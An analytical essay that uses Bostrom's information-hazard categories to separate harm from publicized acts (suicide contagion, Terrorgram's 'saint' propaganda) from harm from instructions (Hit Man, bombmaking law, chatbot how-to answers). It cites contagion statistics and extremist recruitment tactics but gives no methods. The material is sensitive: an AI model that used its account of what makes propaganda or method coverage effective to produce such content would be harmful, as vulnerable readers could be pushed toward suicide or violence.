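# Publicized acts and how-to instructions as two routes from information to harm

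## Publicized acts and instructions as two sources of harm

True information can lead to harm by making people want to do something harmful or by making them able to do it. Suicide researchers have studied the first route for decades, mostly by counting deaths after a famous case reaches the news. People debating dangerous manuals, and lately the answers of AI chatbots, often apply those findings, although a manual mainly affects what people are able to do.

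In 2008 a famous South Korean actress died by suicide, and the country's suicide rate rose over the following months. *Anomie or Imitation*, a study of celebrity suicides in 34 countries by Lutter, Roex and Tisch, begins with this case. The usual explanation is that some people who heard about her death imitated it.

Suppose a man has decided to carry out an attack but does not know how. He finds a manual that lists materials and steps but does not mention anyone who has followed them. If the manual is accurate, it raises his chance of success, but he had decided to attack before he opened it.

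### Bostrom's definition

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition covers both the manual, which enables someone to cause harm, and the news story, which causes harm through its effect on the audience.

The definition covers only true information. Bostrom leaves out harm from falsehoods, such as a false assurance that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because many of the ways they cause harm are obvious. He also leaves out commands. A dictator who orders an invasion causes harm by speaking, but not by giving anyone information.

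The word "hazard" also implies a risk, not a certainty. According to a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The post also corrects the common misuse of the term to mean only knowledge that harms the person who learns it. Bostrom includes such cases, even spoiled film endings, but the larger dangers on his list fall on other people.

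### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom sorts information hazards first by "mode", the form in which information passes from one party to another. The most obvious is the data hazard, the risk from specific, detailed information. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.

An idea hazard can cause harm without detailed instructions. Bostrom writes that for a well-prepared developer, the idea alone of using fission to make a bomb may be enough guidance. Sometimes showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try it and succeed.

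An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. In Bostrom's example, a public debate about defence against viral attacks may signal to an adversary that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a book that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

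Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite research on two graver historical cases. When the Geneva protocols publicly repudiated biological weapons, Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. Both Japan and al-Qaeda were responding to the concern of others they took seriously, and neither learned a technique from it.

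Bostrom's template hazard arises when a person or organization provides a model that others copy, which passes on information without anyone spelling it out. A firm's internal processes or organizational structure can give it an advantage, and a competitor may copy them. Individuals also shape their own personality by emulating someone else, sometimes without noticing.

A signaling hazard concerns what an act or a remark reveals about the person behind it. In Bostrom's example, serious scholars avoid subjects that attract crackpots because they fear looking flaky themselves, and important research goes undone. This hazard has little bearing on the comparison between famous acts and manuals.

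Finally, an evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid description of an event can activate mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not. Bostrom gives no specific example there, but one from later in his paper fits well. A vivid account of a great wine can harm a recovering alcoholic even though it teaches them nothing about how to get a drink.

### Where imitation belongs

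Bostrom also classifies hazards a second way, by the kind of damage they do. Here he places imitation of other people among the risks of irrationality and error. He calls it "role model hazard", the risk that bad examples will corrupt the people who spend time around them. He explicitly treats this as the template hazard of bad role models, and he thinks it affects even people who know that the model is bad and would rather not follow it. His everyday examples are an aspiring stylist who reads too much trash and a child with delinquent friends.

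Bostrom's next example is the Werther effect, in which copycat suicides follow publicity. The name comes from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide. Bostrom writes that a wave of suicides among young men swept Europe after the book appeared.

The evidence for that part of the story is weaker than he suggests. Reliable suicide figures for the period do not exist, and searches of old newspapers have found only scattered deaths that reporters linked to the novel. David Phillips, the sociologist who coined the term in 1974, wrote that nobody had conclusively demonstrated widespread imitation of Werther. The modern evidence is much better, and the strongest of it concerns news about real people. *The Impact of a Widely Publicized Celebrity Suicide on Suicide Related Internet Search Activity* (2022), for instance, cites a meta-analysis in which suicide rates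 rose by 8 to 18 percent after celebrity suicides.

Bostrom classifies the Werther effect under role models, and role models under templates, so it is natural to read studies of contagion as evidence about template hazards. A contagion effect is a rise in similar acts after one act receives publicity. The publicity supplies an exemplar, a particular act or person presented vividly that others may imitate.

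The fit is good but not perfect. Bostrom explains the influence of role models as a sort of "social osmosis" that comes with prolonged exposure, whereas the South Korean suicide rate rose within months of a single death. Heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide also presents a model, often in vivid terms, while calling attention to suicide as an option. A later rise in deaths therefore cannot, by itself, be attributed specifically to template, evocation or attention.

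A publicized example can also convey a method. *Youth Suicide in Japan* recounts that after the Japanese idol Yukiko Okada died by suicide in 1986, many young people, especially her fans, used the same method. The coverage had given them a person to imitate and some information about the method.

### Willingness and ability

Bostrom lists many categories, but someone judging a text can start by asking whether it makes more people willing to act and whether it makes those who do act more able to succeed.

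Security analysts routinely ask about both an adversary's intent and his capability. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience*, which takes its terms from a 2010 US Department of Homeland Security lexicon, lists an adversary's "intent and capability" among the things that are hard to evaluate. Bostrom makes nearly the same distinction but does not base his scheme on it. His example of an adversarial risk is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home. The burglar already wants to steal, and the information only improves his odds. Elsewhere Bostrom contrasts "instrumental" hazards, such as the idea of a nuclear bomb, with ideological ones, in which information combines with a person's false beliefs and leads him in a bad direction.

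Most of the six modes act mainly on either ability or willingness. Data and idea hazards act mainly on ability, because they give a person data or an idea to work with. Template and evocation hazards, in the cases relevant here, act mainly on willingness. Attention hazards can act on either. They save a determined attacker some searching, and they can also suggest an option to someone who had not been considering it, as with al-Qaeda.

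Willingness and ability multiply. Suppose that *N* people come across a piece of information, that a share *w* of them attempt the act, and that a share *s* of the attempts succeed. The expected number of completed acts is then

*N* × *w* × *s*

Suppose ten million people see a report, one in a million of them makes an attempt, and one attempt in five succeeds. That gives ten attempts and two completed acts. If publicity doubles the share of people who make an attempt, there are twenty attempts and four completed acts. If instructions double the success rate instead, there are still ten attempts, but four completed acts. If both happen, there are eight completed acts.

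When one factor in the product is close to zero, even a large increase in the other produces little harm. Because a success rate cannot exceed one, instructions add little to an act that almost anyone could carry out without help, and the harm depends almost entirely on how many people want to do it. Instructions can matter far more for an act at which almost everyone who tries fails, such as building a biological weapon. A manual for such an act may also have a small *N* and a high *w*, since the people who look for it are not a random sample of the public.

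Models of biological risk separate an actor's intent from the actor's success. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) describes a chain that starts with intent and runs through several steps, all of which the actor must complete. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses one factor for the share of capable people who would attempt an attack in a given year, and separate factors for success in the laboratory and in the operation.

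Righetti's work also shows why motivation and ability are not fully independent. Someone willing to keep trying for a year is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after a month, so motivation affects ability. Ability may also affect motivation. In his scenario with AI coaching, Righetti raises both the success rates of people without doctorates in laboratory biology and the rate at which they try. He notes that AI might increase motivation or make bioterrorism more salient, although the AI capabilities he defines for his model do not cover either effect.

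The ability to cause harm also depends on who the reader is and what they already have. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same information can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in the hands of a would-be bioterrorist. The two differ in money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Lewis and colleagues argue that information poses a high risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available.

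Researchers who test AI systems call this kind of gain "uplift", meaning how much a source of help improves a person's success at a task compared with the help they could get anyway. A copy of a well-known manual may give no uplift to someone who owns the original. But Bostrom warns that further discussion of a public idea can still do harm by making the idea more prominent. The same text may add nothing to the ability of people who were already searching and still reach someone who was not.

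### The question about AI-written instructions

A method description tells a reader how to carry out an act, whether or not it mentions anyone who has done it. A chatbot asked for one will often give only the steps, without a story or a famous person. Such an answer is primarily a data hazard by Bostrom's definitions.

Institutions that write rules about dangerous information mostly have this kind in mind. The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guide to how its models should behave, prohibits providing "information hazards". The rule forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit or harmful activities but permits neutral, factual information without them. Praise for violent extremism falls under a different rule. OpenAI thus applies Bostrom's general term to roughly one of his six modes and covers at least part of the willingness side separately. *Inside our approach to the Model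 Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's prohibitions on concrete safety risks as hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. In biosecurity, RAND's Meselson Center has drawn up a procedure for deciding whether to disclose hazardous research findings, also out of concern that the knowledge will help a malicious actor create a threat.

Other writers on AI use "information hazards" differently. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, includes misinformation and disinformation under the term, though Bostrom excluded them. Anyone who finds the term in a policy or study has to check which meaning the writer intends before deciding what evidence applies.

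Evidence about imitation may also be relevant to instructions. A fluent, matter-of-fact answer could make an act seem more ordinary, or could focus a vague thought on one option. Either effect would make a person more willing to act, and Bostrom's attention and evocation hazards give reasons to take the possibility seriously.

The case against applying these findings directly to chatbots seems stronger. Studies of celebrity suicide measure what happens when news of a person's suicide reaches a whole population, most of whom did not ask for it. A chatbot's description of a method reaches one user who did ask, and it usually doesn't feature a person like the one whose influence those studies try to detect. The size of the contagion effect therefore does not show whether instructions are dangerous. Even if a study found no contagion, instructions could still make a larger share of attempts fatal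 without increasing the number of attempts.

The harm from an AI-written description depends largely on who is asking. A user who has already decided to act can hardly become more willing, so almost all of the harm comes from uplift. For a curious or ambivalent user, a description could both provide uplift and increase willingness, though whether a plain description increases willingness at all is an empirical question.

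Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm, but he does not estimate the size of either effect. He expressly declines to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He adds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist.

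## How to sort a text into example, instruction or both

Calling something a copycat crime does not show whether a film, for example, gave the offender a reason to act or only a method. To find that out, one has to look at what the film contains. Surette (2022), in *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals*, counts a crime as a copycat if its occurrence or its form depends on the media's portrayal of an earlier crime. This definition covers both a man who robs a shop because a film made robbery look glamorous and a habitual robber who borrows a technique from the same film. Surette also recounts early complaints about each route. In 1728 a pamphleteer blamed a play, *The Beggar's Opera*, for turning an honest young man into a highway robber, and in 1828 a newspaper editorialist worried that thieves were learning other thieves' techniques from crime reports.

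### Five questions to ask

Five questions, asked in order, show which of Bostrom's modes a text involves:

1. Does it present a person, group or act that a reader could identify with? (template hazard)
2. Does it give steps that a reader could follow, or specific facts that a reader could use? (data hazard)
3. Does it reveal an option the reader did not know about, or prove that a doubtful one works? (idea hazard)
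4. Does it single out one option among several that the reader already knew? (attention hazard)
5. Does its style arouse the reader, where a dry account of the same facts would not? (evocation hazard)

The list omits signaling, which concerns the speaker's reputation. The questions about people and steps come first because their answers largely determine whether studies of imitation or tests of uplift are the relevant evidence. The remaining questions cover effects that a quick reading tends to miss, such as those of a list of targets without instructions.

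Deleting parts of a text helps show whether it contains instructions, an example or both. The first check is to delete every sentence about who acted, why they did it and what became of them. If what remains would still let a reader do something they could not do before, the text contains instructions. The second check is to restore those sentences and delete the steps. If what remains includes someone a reader might admire, pity or want to resemble, the text contains an example.

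Usable facts don't always look like instructions. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by the law professor Eugene Volokh and others, gives the example of a news story that reveals a witness's name and so unintentionally helps a criminal intimidate or kill the witness. The story contains no steps, but it provides the name the criminal needed.

The answers also depend on the reader. A sentence that reveals an option to a teenager may only remind a chemist of it. If a text has a mass audience, it is safest to assume that both will see it and to answer yes to both questions.

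Bostrom's definition excludes commands and falsehoods, so this procedure doesn't apply to a post that orders readers to attack someone, however dangerous the post is. Propaganda often mixes orders and lies with accurate information, and the procedure applies only to the accurate information.

### An exemplar is more than a template

A template can affect either willingness or ability, so finding one in a text does not settle how to sort the text. Bostrom's template hazard covers bad role models, but also a firm's processes and organizational structure, which are know-how. When he discusses military research, he lists ideas, templates and attention as forms in which information can leak to an enemy, who then replicates the achievement. The enemy already wanted to win the war, so the template increases its ability to fight rather than its willingness.

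A court record might set out how a smuggling ring divided its work among its members. Another gang could copy the arrangement, even though the record has no list of steps and nobody in it is admirable. Anyone who finds a template therefore has to ask what a reader would copy from it. A way of organizing work counts as instruction, although Bostrom also uses the label "template" for a delinquent friend.

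A single example can also fall under several of Bostrom's modes. An exemplar is vivid by definition, and Bostrom assigns vividness to evocation rather than templates. Coverage of a famous attack usually draws attention to one kind of attack. It may also prove that the attack is feasible, and if the reporter explains how the attacker did it, the coverage contains data too. Classifying the coverage only as a "template hazard" therefore misses up to four other modes.

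An editor can remove some of these elements and still publish the story. Cutting the method removes most of the data, and plain prose reduces the evocation. But the story still centres on a person whom readers could imitate.

### How one example can both teach and embolden

The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished between learning how to do something by watching it and losing one's inhibitions about doing it. Texas Wesleyan University's *Biological Explanations of Observational Learning* credits him and Richard Walters with separating three kinds of change in 1963, and Portland State University's *PSY 311U* lecture notes define them.

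In the modeling effect, the observer learns a response that they had little or no chance of producing before. In disinhibition, the observer already knows how to perform the act but holds back because other people disapprove of it. Seeing someone rewarded for the act, or simply get away with it, makes the observer more likely to do it too. Seeing someone punished has the opposite effect, called inhibition. Response facilitation, which resembles an attention hazard, occurs when someone else's behaviour prompts an act that the observer could already perform.

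Suppose a television report shows that a man got past the guards at a public building and attacked an official. One viewer had never thought of the route he took and learns it from the report. Another had known about the route for years but assumed that anyone who tried it would fail. Seeing the man succeed emboldens this viewer.

Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Observational Learning* explains why one effect can occur without the other. In his account, people imitate a model only if they notice what the model does, remember it, can turn the memory into action, and have a motive to perform it. "People do not perform everything they learn," he writes. They also rarely perform skillfully at first, because they usually have to adjust what they do until it matches what they had in mind. Someone can therefore come away from a report of a difficult attack with more confidence but hardly any more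 competence, largely because neither watching nor reading conveys tacit knowledge.

But Bandura also gives a reason to doubt that instructions affect only ability. A model's effect on motivation depends partly on whether observers think they could perform the act themselves and expect similar results. Clear instructions could strengthen that belief in someone who was holding back because the act seemed too hard, so even a text that describes no one might make a reader more willing. The same reasoning implies that some examples discourage imitation, since Bandura writes that seeing similar people fail puts observers off.

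### Sorting four texts

The table applies the questions to four kinds of text. Terrorgram is a white supremacist network that operated on the messaging platform Telegram.

| | News story that names a method | Dry technical manual | Terrorgram's propaganda | Chatbot's how-to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or act to identify with | Yes | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Steps or usable facts | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it refuses |
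| New or newly proven option | For some readers | Sometimes | For some readers | Sometimes |
| One option singled out | Yes | If it recommends one | Yes | Often |
| Arousing style | Depends on the treatment | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Main effect | Willingness | Ability | Both | Ability |

**A news story that names a method** is mainly an example. If the act takes no skill, naming the method does little to make anyone more able to do it, but it can still steer people who were already at risk toward that method. Researchers call it substitution when people switch methods but the number who act stays the same. Substitution can increase deaths if the new method is more often fatal. An editor who leaves out the method reduces that risk, but readers can still identify with the person who died.

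A text counts as a dry technical manual only if its style really is dry, and its title is a poor guide to that. *Hit Man*, a 130-page book that a hired killer used to prepare three murders in 1993, was subtitled "A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors". In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit found that, besides giving detailed instructions, the book "emboldens the killer" wherever a reader might hesitate. Its author addressed readers directly, presented killing as proof of manhood, and reassured them that they need fear neither failure nor punishment, the two expectations that Bandura's account would suggest looking for. The narrator, a self-described professional, also gives readers someone to identify with, so *Hit Man* counts as both instruction and example.

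The leaders of the Terrorgram network put examples and instructions in separate pieces of propaganda. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described a manual with bombmaking instructions and a documentary of nearly 30 minutes that celebrated 105 white supremacist attacks between 1968 and 2021. The film's opening message called the attackers "Saints". Prosecutors said one of the leaders, Dallas Humber, narrated both works. The manual would count as instruction and the film as example if each stood alone, but followers of the same channels could get both, so the collection has to be sorted as a whole. The leaders also circulated a list of "high-value targets" for assassination, which singles out options as an attention hazard does.

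Humber had a theory of how the film and similar material worked. According to Clarke, in *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Remarks Announcing Charges Against Leaders*, Humber said the "canonization of mass shooters" made aspiring attackers more willing to act, because they could hope for sainthood and inspire others in turn. That is a propagandist's account of her own method, so it is good evidence of what she intended but weak evidence that it succeeded. A manifesto by a man who stabbed five people outside a mosque in Turkey is better evidence of the material's influence. Clarke said he had asked for recognition as a saint and cited Terrorgram publications. The material had clearly reached him, and he had adopted its language, but nobody can tell from a manifesto whether he would have attacked without it.

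In August 2025 Humber pleaded guilty to all the charges against her. She admitted, among other things, that the group gave followers "technical, inspirational, and operational guidance", according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes*. A judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison that December, according to the department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*, which links the group to attacks and plots including the stabbing in Turkey and plots against energy facilities in New Jersey and Tennessee. The balance between the two routes probably differed from case to case. A stabbing takes little technical knowledge, so the promise of sainthood likely mattered more there than any manual, while disabling an energy facility takes more knowledge.

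A chatbot's answer to a how-to question usually sorts the same way as a dry manual, with two differences. First, if a user asks for the best way to do something and the chatbot picks one, it has singled out an option as well as explained it. Second, the user can ask follow-up questions. The Fourth Circuit judges wrote that the instructions in *Hit Man* were so detailed that "it is as if the instructor were literally present", but the book could not answer a reader who got stuck.

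Sorting a chatbot's answer on its own may also miss what came before it. If the user has spent an hour discussing a famous attacker with the chatbot, or the chatbot has been encouraging them, the conversation contains more than instructions, so the text to sort is the whole conversation.

### Incitement and instruction in law

American courts treat urging a crime differently from explaining how to commit one. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that under the First Amendment, the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to cause it.

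The publisher of *Hit Man*, Paladin Enterprises, invoked that rule when the victims' relatives sued it for aiding and abetting the murders. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* that a trial judge accepted the argument and dismissed the suit, but the appeals court reversed the decision. The appeals judges held that step-by-step instructions for murder were not abstract advocacy and that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. Their decision was easier because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The case never reached a jury. After the Supreme Court declined to hear it, the publisher's insurer chose not to risk a trial, according to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, and Paladin withdrew the book from its catalogue.

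Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. In a 1997 report to Congress, the Justice Department supported new legislation but warned that the First Amendment would severely limit any indiscriminate ban on bombmaking information. Congress passed a narrower law, section 842(p) of title 18. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the speaker intends it to help someone commit a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. Either offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and neither requires the violence to be imminent.

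Prosecutors in the Terrorgram case brought both kinds of charge. The 15 counts listed in the Justice Department's *Leaders of Transnational Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes* include seven for soliciting hate crimes or the murder of federal officials and two for distributing bombmaking instructions. Humber's guilty plea does not prove the allegations against her co-defendant, Matthew Allison, who faced the same counts.

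Australia's parliament made a similar distinction in its 2005 offences on suicide-related material sent over the internet and other communications services. One offence covers material that counsels or incites suicide, and another covers material that promotes a particular method or gives instruction on it. The offences separate inciting from instructing, but they group promoting a method with explaining it, even though promotion could affect a person's willingness to act.

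These legal categories are a less reliable guide to effects than they look. Incitement requires urging, but an example can influence people without anyone urging them to act. The Fourth Circuit judges said their ruling would not make broadcasters liable whenever someone copied a crime from a film or a news report, because broadcasters presumably do not intend to help criminals. Most of what contagion researchers study is therefore neither incitement nor criminal instruction.

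Intent is the other difference. A manual gives a reader the same help whether or not its publisher hoped it would lead to murder, but only a publisher who hoped for that resembles Paladin. Section 842(p) can apply to companies, so it could in principle apply to an AI developer. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer intended a crime or knew of the user's plan, which would be hard when a model answers questions from millions of strangers.

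Volokh defines "crime-facilitating speech" by its effects. In the abstract of a talk announced by Stanford CIS (2004), he describes it as communication that conveys information and, intentionally or not, makes it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them. This is close to the ability side of the distinction, but information that makes a crime safer for the criminal also removes a reason not to commit it, so it may increase willingness too.

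Volokh's suggested rule, which a commenter on Schneier on Security (2005) quoted from a draft, protects such speech with three exceptions. He would allow restrictions when a speaker gives the information to one person or a small group, knowing that they are likely to use it for crime. He would also allow restrictions on the few kinds of speech with almost no lawful value, and on information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it has valuable lawful uses.

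His exception for small audiences is relevant to chatbots, which answer one person at a time. An author cannot know what a book's readers are planning, but a chatbot's user has sometimes just described a plan, and that user is far more likely than a typical reader to use the same steps.

### Whether the overlap makes sorting useless

One could object that these categories seem pointless because most dangerous texts belong in more than one. *Hit Man* contained both instructions and encouragement, Terrorgram's leaders deliberately provided both, and a single news report can teach one viewer and embolden another.

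The objection fails because a text doesn't need a single label. The five questions produce a set of answers, and a mixed set is still informative. The Fourth Circuit judges took roughly this approach to *Hit Man*. They treated its instructions as the assistance that could make Paladin, its publisher, liable, and its promotion of murder as evidence of Paladin's intent, whether or not the promotion could have supported liability by itself.

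Film censors also worked with overlapping categories. The Hays Code, which Hollywood adopted in the 1930s, barred films from presenting crimes in a way that inspires "a desire for imitation". It had separate rules against showing the methods of theft, arson and smuggling in detail. The two concerns were not fully separate, since Surette's extracts show that the code also required that "the technique of murder" not inspire imitation. Even so, a director could tell that a glamorous thief and a detailed safe-cracking scene were different problems, and that cutting the scene would not make the thief less glamorous.

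Surette concludes that the media more often act as a "rudder" for crime than as a "trigger", meaning they more often shape a crime than cause one. That conclusion depends on separating the form a crime takes from whether it happens.

The overlap causes difficulty when the same sentences have both effects. If an editor cuts the praise from a manual but leaves the steps, the steps may still persuade a hesitant reader that the act is feasible, and the editor could remove that effect only by cutting them too.

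## How to read the studies of imitation after publicity

Researchers who study imitation compare the number of suicides after a publicized death with the number expected without the publicity. They have to estimate the expected number, and the size of the effect they find depends partly on how they estimate it.

Later studies followed the method of Phillips (1974), *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*. Phillips listed suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. He estimated the expected number of suicides for each month by averaging the counts from the same month one year earlier and one year later. When a Ku Klux Klan leader killed himself in November 1965, for example, the Novembers of 1964 and 1966 averaged 1,652 suicides and that November had 1,710, so Phillips counted 58 extra deaths. Suicides rose above the expected number after 26 of the 33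 stories, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if the stories made no difference.

Phillips also looked for other explanations. Grief seemed an unlikely cause, because suicides did not rise significantly after the deaths of eight US presidents. The rise was larger the longer a story stayed on the front page of the New York Daily News, and it did not begin before the month of the story. Bollen and Phillips later confirmed the timing in *Imitative Suicides*, using daily suicide figures and stories on television news. Suicides increased only after the broadcasts, and the effect probably lasted no more than ten days.

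All these studies try to measure the effect of a publicized act by a particular person. Most of the people in Phillips's sample were not widely known until they died, but later researchers concentrated on celebrities. Phillips and the later researchers typically recorded that a death had been in the news and did not measure how much a reader could learn from the coverage, so a report that gave the cause of death in one word counted the same as one that described it at length.

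Researchers usually count deaths, so they see only the product *N* × *w* × *s*, not the separate factors. A rise in deaths could mean that more people attempted suicide or that more of the attempts were fatal.

### The 2020 meta-analysis

The best summary of this research is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), a meta-analysis (a weighted average of the results of separate studies) by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. They found 31 suitable studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, judged 11 to be at serious risk of bias, and used the other 20 in their main analyses. Their results are rate ratios, in which 1.00 means no change and 1.13 means 13 percent more deaths than expected.

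| Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides after a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| Suicides by the celebrity's method, where the media reported it | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| All suicides, per additional article on suicide in general | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

A 13 percent rise is large for a whole population. In *Suicide and the media*, a linked BMJ editorial, Gunnell and Biddle (2020) calculate that it would mean about 70 additional deaths in the United Kingdom, where 542 people a month died by suicide in 2018.

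The "8 to 18 percent" often quoted for this result is the uncertainty about the average rise, not the range of effects that different celebrities have. The individual studies differed by much more than chance would explain. The average rise was 17 percent in studies of entertainers and 8 percent in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians most people had probably never heard of. Gunnell and Biddle acknowledge that a single figure for such a varied set of studies could be misleading.

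The average is fairly stable, though. Three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out two of them, the average increase dropped to 10 percent. It was also 10 percent when they added the studies at serious risk of bias.

The analysis of all suicides showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower than 13 percent if studies that found no effect went unpublished. The studies are also observational, so something else happening at the same time could have caused part of a rise in suicides.

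An older way to summarize the field is to count how many studies found an effect. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers. Of these, 69 reported a harmful effect of media stories, 16 reported no imitation, and the rest included mixed results and a few protective effects. This count doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it mixes news with films and television dramas.

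### What the result for general reporting means

The ratio of 1.002 is the change per article, while 1.13 is the change per celebrity death, however many articles the death generated. If each article raised suicides by 0.2 percent and the increases compounded, about 60 articles would produce a 13 percent rise. The confidence interval for the per-article ratio includes no effect, so we can't tell from these data whether this happens. We therefore can't conclude from the low ratio that only celebrity suicides matter.

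The results also call for caution because four of the five studies came from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and most looked only at the following day. The researchers also used broad keywords to find articles, so they probably combined reports that could do harm with reports that could help, such as stories of people who recovered from a crisis. Gunnell and Biddle point to a US study of suicide clusters among young people that did look at what the reports contained. Clusters were more likely where newspapers had put a suicide on the front page, described the method or given a detailed account.

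A newer study from one Tokyo hospital, *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting* (2025), measured admissions after suicide attempts instead of deaths. Admissions rose in the week after ordinary newspaper reports of suicide. Data from one hospital can't show whether the same happens elsewhere. But attempts are a better guide than deaths to how many people became willing to act, because a count of deaths misses everyone who survived an attempt.

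### The estimate for Robin Williams

Robin Williams died by suicide on August 11, 2014, and American news organizations reported the details widely. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) fitted a statistical model to monthly US suicides from January 1999 to July 2014, allowing for seasons and trends. The model predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December 2014, but there were 18,690, an excess of 1,841.

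Deaths were 10.9 percent higher than expected. The paper gives the increase as 9.85 percent because it divides the excess by observed deaths instead of expected deaths. As a check, the researchers used the same method to predict deaths in the last five months of 2013, and the prediction was accurate.

The estimated number of excess suicides depends considerably on the method. For August 2014, Fink and colleagues expected 3,586 suicides, while Phillips's averaging would have given 3,746. Since 4,003 people died by suicide that month, the excess is 417 by the first method and 257 by the second. Averaging gives a smaller excess partly because it includes August 2015, when the number of suicides was also high.

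The high numbers in 2015 also cast some doubt on the full total of 1,841. Monthly suicides stayed near the top of the model's predicted range throughout that year, long after news coverage peaked. The effect of Williams's death may have lasted that long, but the underlying trend may instead have turned upward for other reasons, in which case some of the excess in late 2014 was part of that trend. The excess of about 1,000 deaths in August and September is easier to attribute to his death because it coincided with the heaviest coverage.

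A more recent analysis also suggests a short effect. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) used national data on suicides and on calls to the US suicide prevention lifeline to model how suicidal thoughts and deaths spread through a population, much like a disease. In the model, contagion rates jumped after Williams's death and returned to normal after two weeks, although the number of people thinking about suicide stayed high for longer. The paper reports that the excess was about twice as large as after the deaths of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain in 2018. It also cites a study that found no significant rise in England and Wales after Williams's death, so even a very famous person's suicide does not have the same effect everywhere.

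Judging by the model, publicity made more people consider suicide, which would be an effect on willingness. The evidence for this is mostly the rise in calls, which Shaman and colleagues acknowledge can also result from media or public service campaigns. They estimate that the rate at which contagion led people already thinking about suicide to die roughly tripled. Their model does not distinguish between methods, so this could have happened because those people became more determined or because they switched to a more lethal method.

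### Does the 30 percent figure isolate information about the method?

The second result, a 30 percent rise "when the suicide method used by the celebrity was reported", comes from comparing deaths by the same method before and after news of a celebrity's death. The researchers used only celebrity deaths whose method had been reported, so they did not compare coverage that included the method with coverage that left it out, although the wording sounds as if they did. Every reader who learned the method from this coverage also learned that a famous person had died, so the 30 percent includes the effects of both.

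A calculation shows how the two main results fit together. Suppose a country would normally have 100 suicides in a month, and a celebrity's suicide raises the total by 13 percent, to 113. If the celebrity's method normally accounts for 25 of the 100 deaths, a 30 percent rise adds 7.5 deaths by that method, and the other 5.5 extra deaths are by other methods. If the method normally accounts for 40 deaths, the same rise adds 12, which leaves one extra death by other methods.

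The method's usual share therefore matters a great deal, and it varies between countries. According to a 12-year quasi-experimental study in South Korea, the most common method there accounts for about half of all suicides. If a method accounts for 50 of every 100 suicides, a 30 percent rise would add 15 deaths by that method. For the total to rise by only 13, deaths by other methods would have to fall by two, which would mean at least some substitution.

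These sums are only illustrative, because the two ratios come from different sets of studies. Ten studies contributed to both averages, four only to the figure for all suicides, and one only to the figure for the same method. There may be no country where both ratios apply exactly.

The data on Williams avoid this problem because Fink and colleagues counted both kinds of death in the same country over the same months. His method normally accounted for about a quarter of US suicides. Deaths by that method were 32.3 percent higher than expected, and deaths by all other methods were 3.1 percent higher. His method accounted for 1,353 extra deaths, roughly three quarters of the total excess. In the made-up example with a share of 25, the method accounts for a little under 60 percent of the excess.

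Even three quarters is only the share of extra deaths in which people used Williams's method. It doesn't show that learning about the method caused that share of the deaths, since some people may have chosen the method to imitate Williams.

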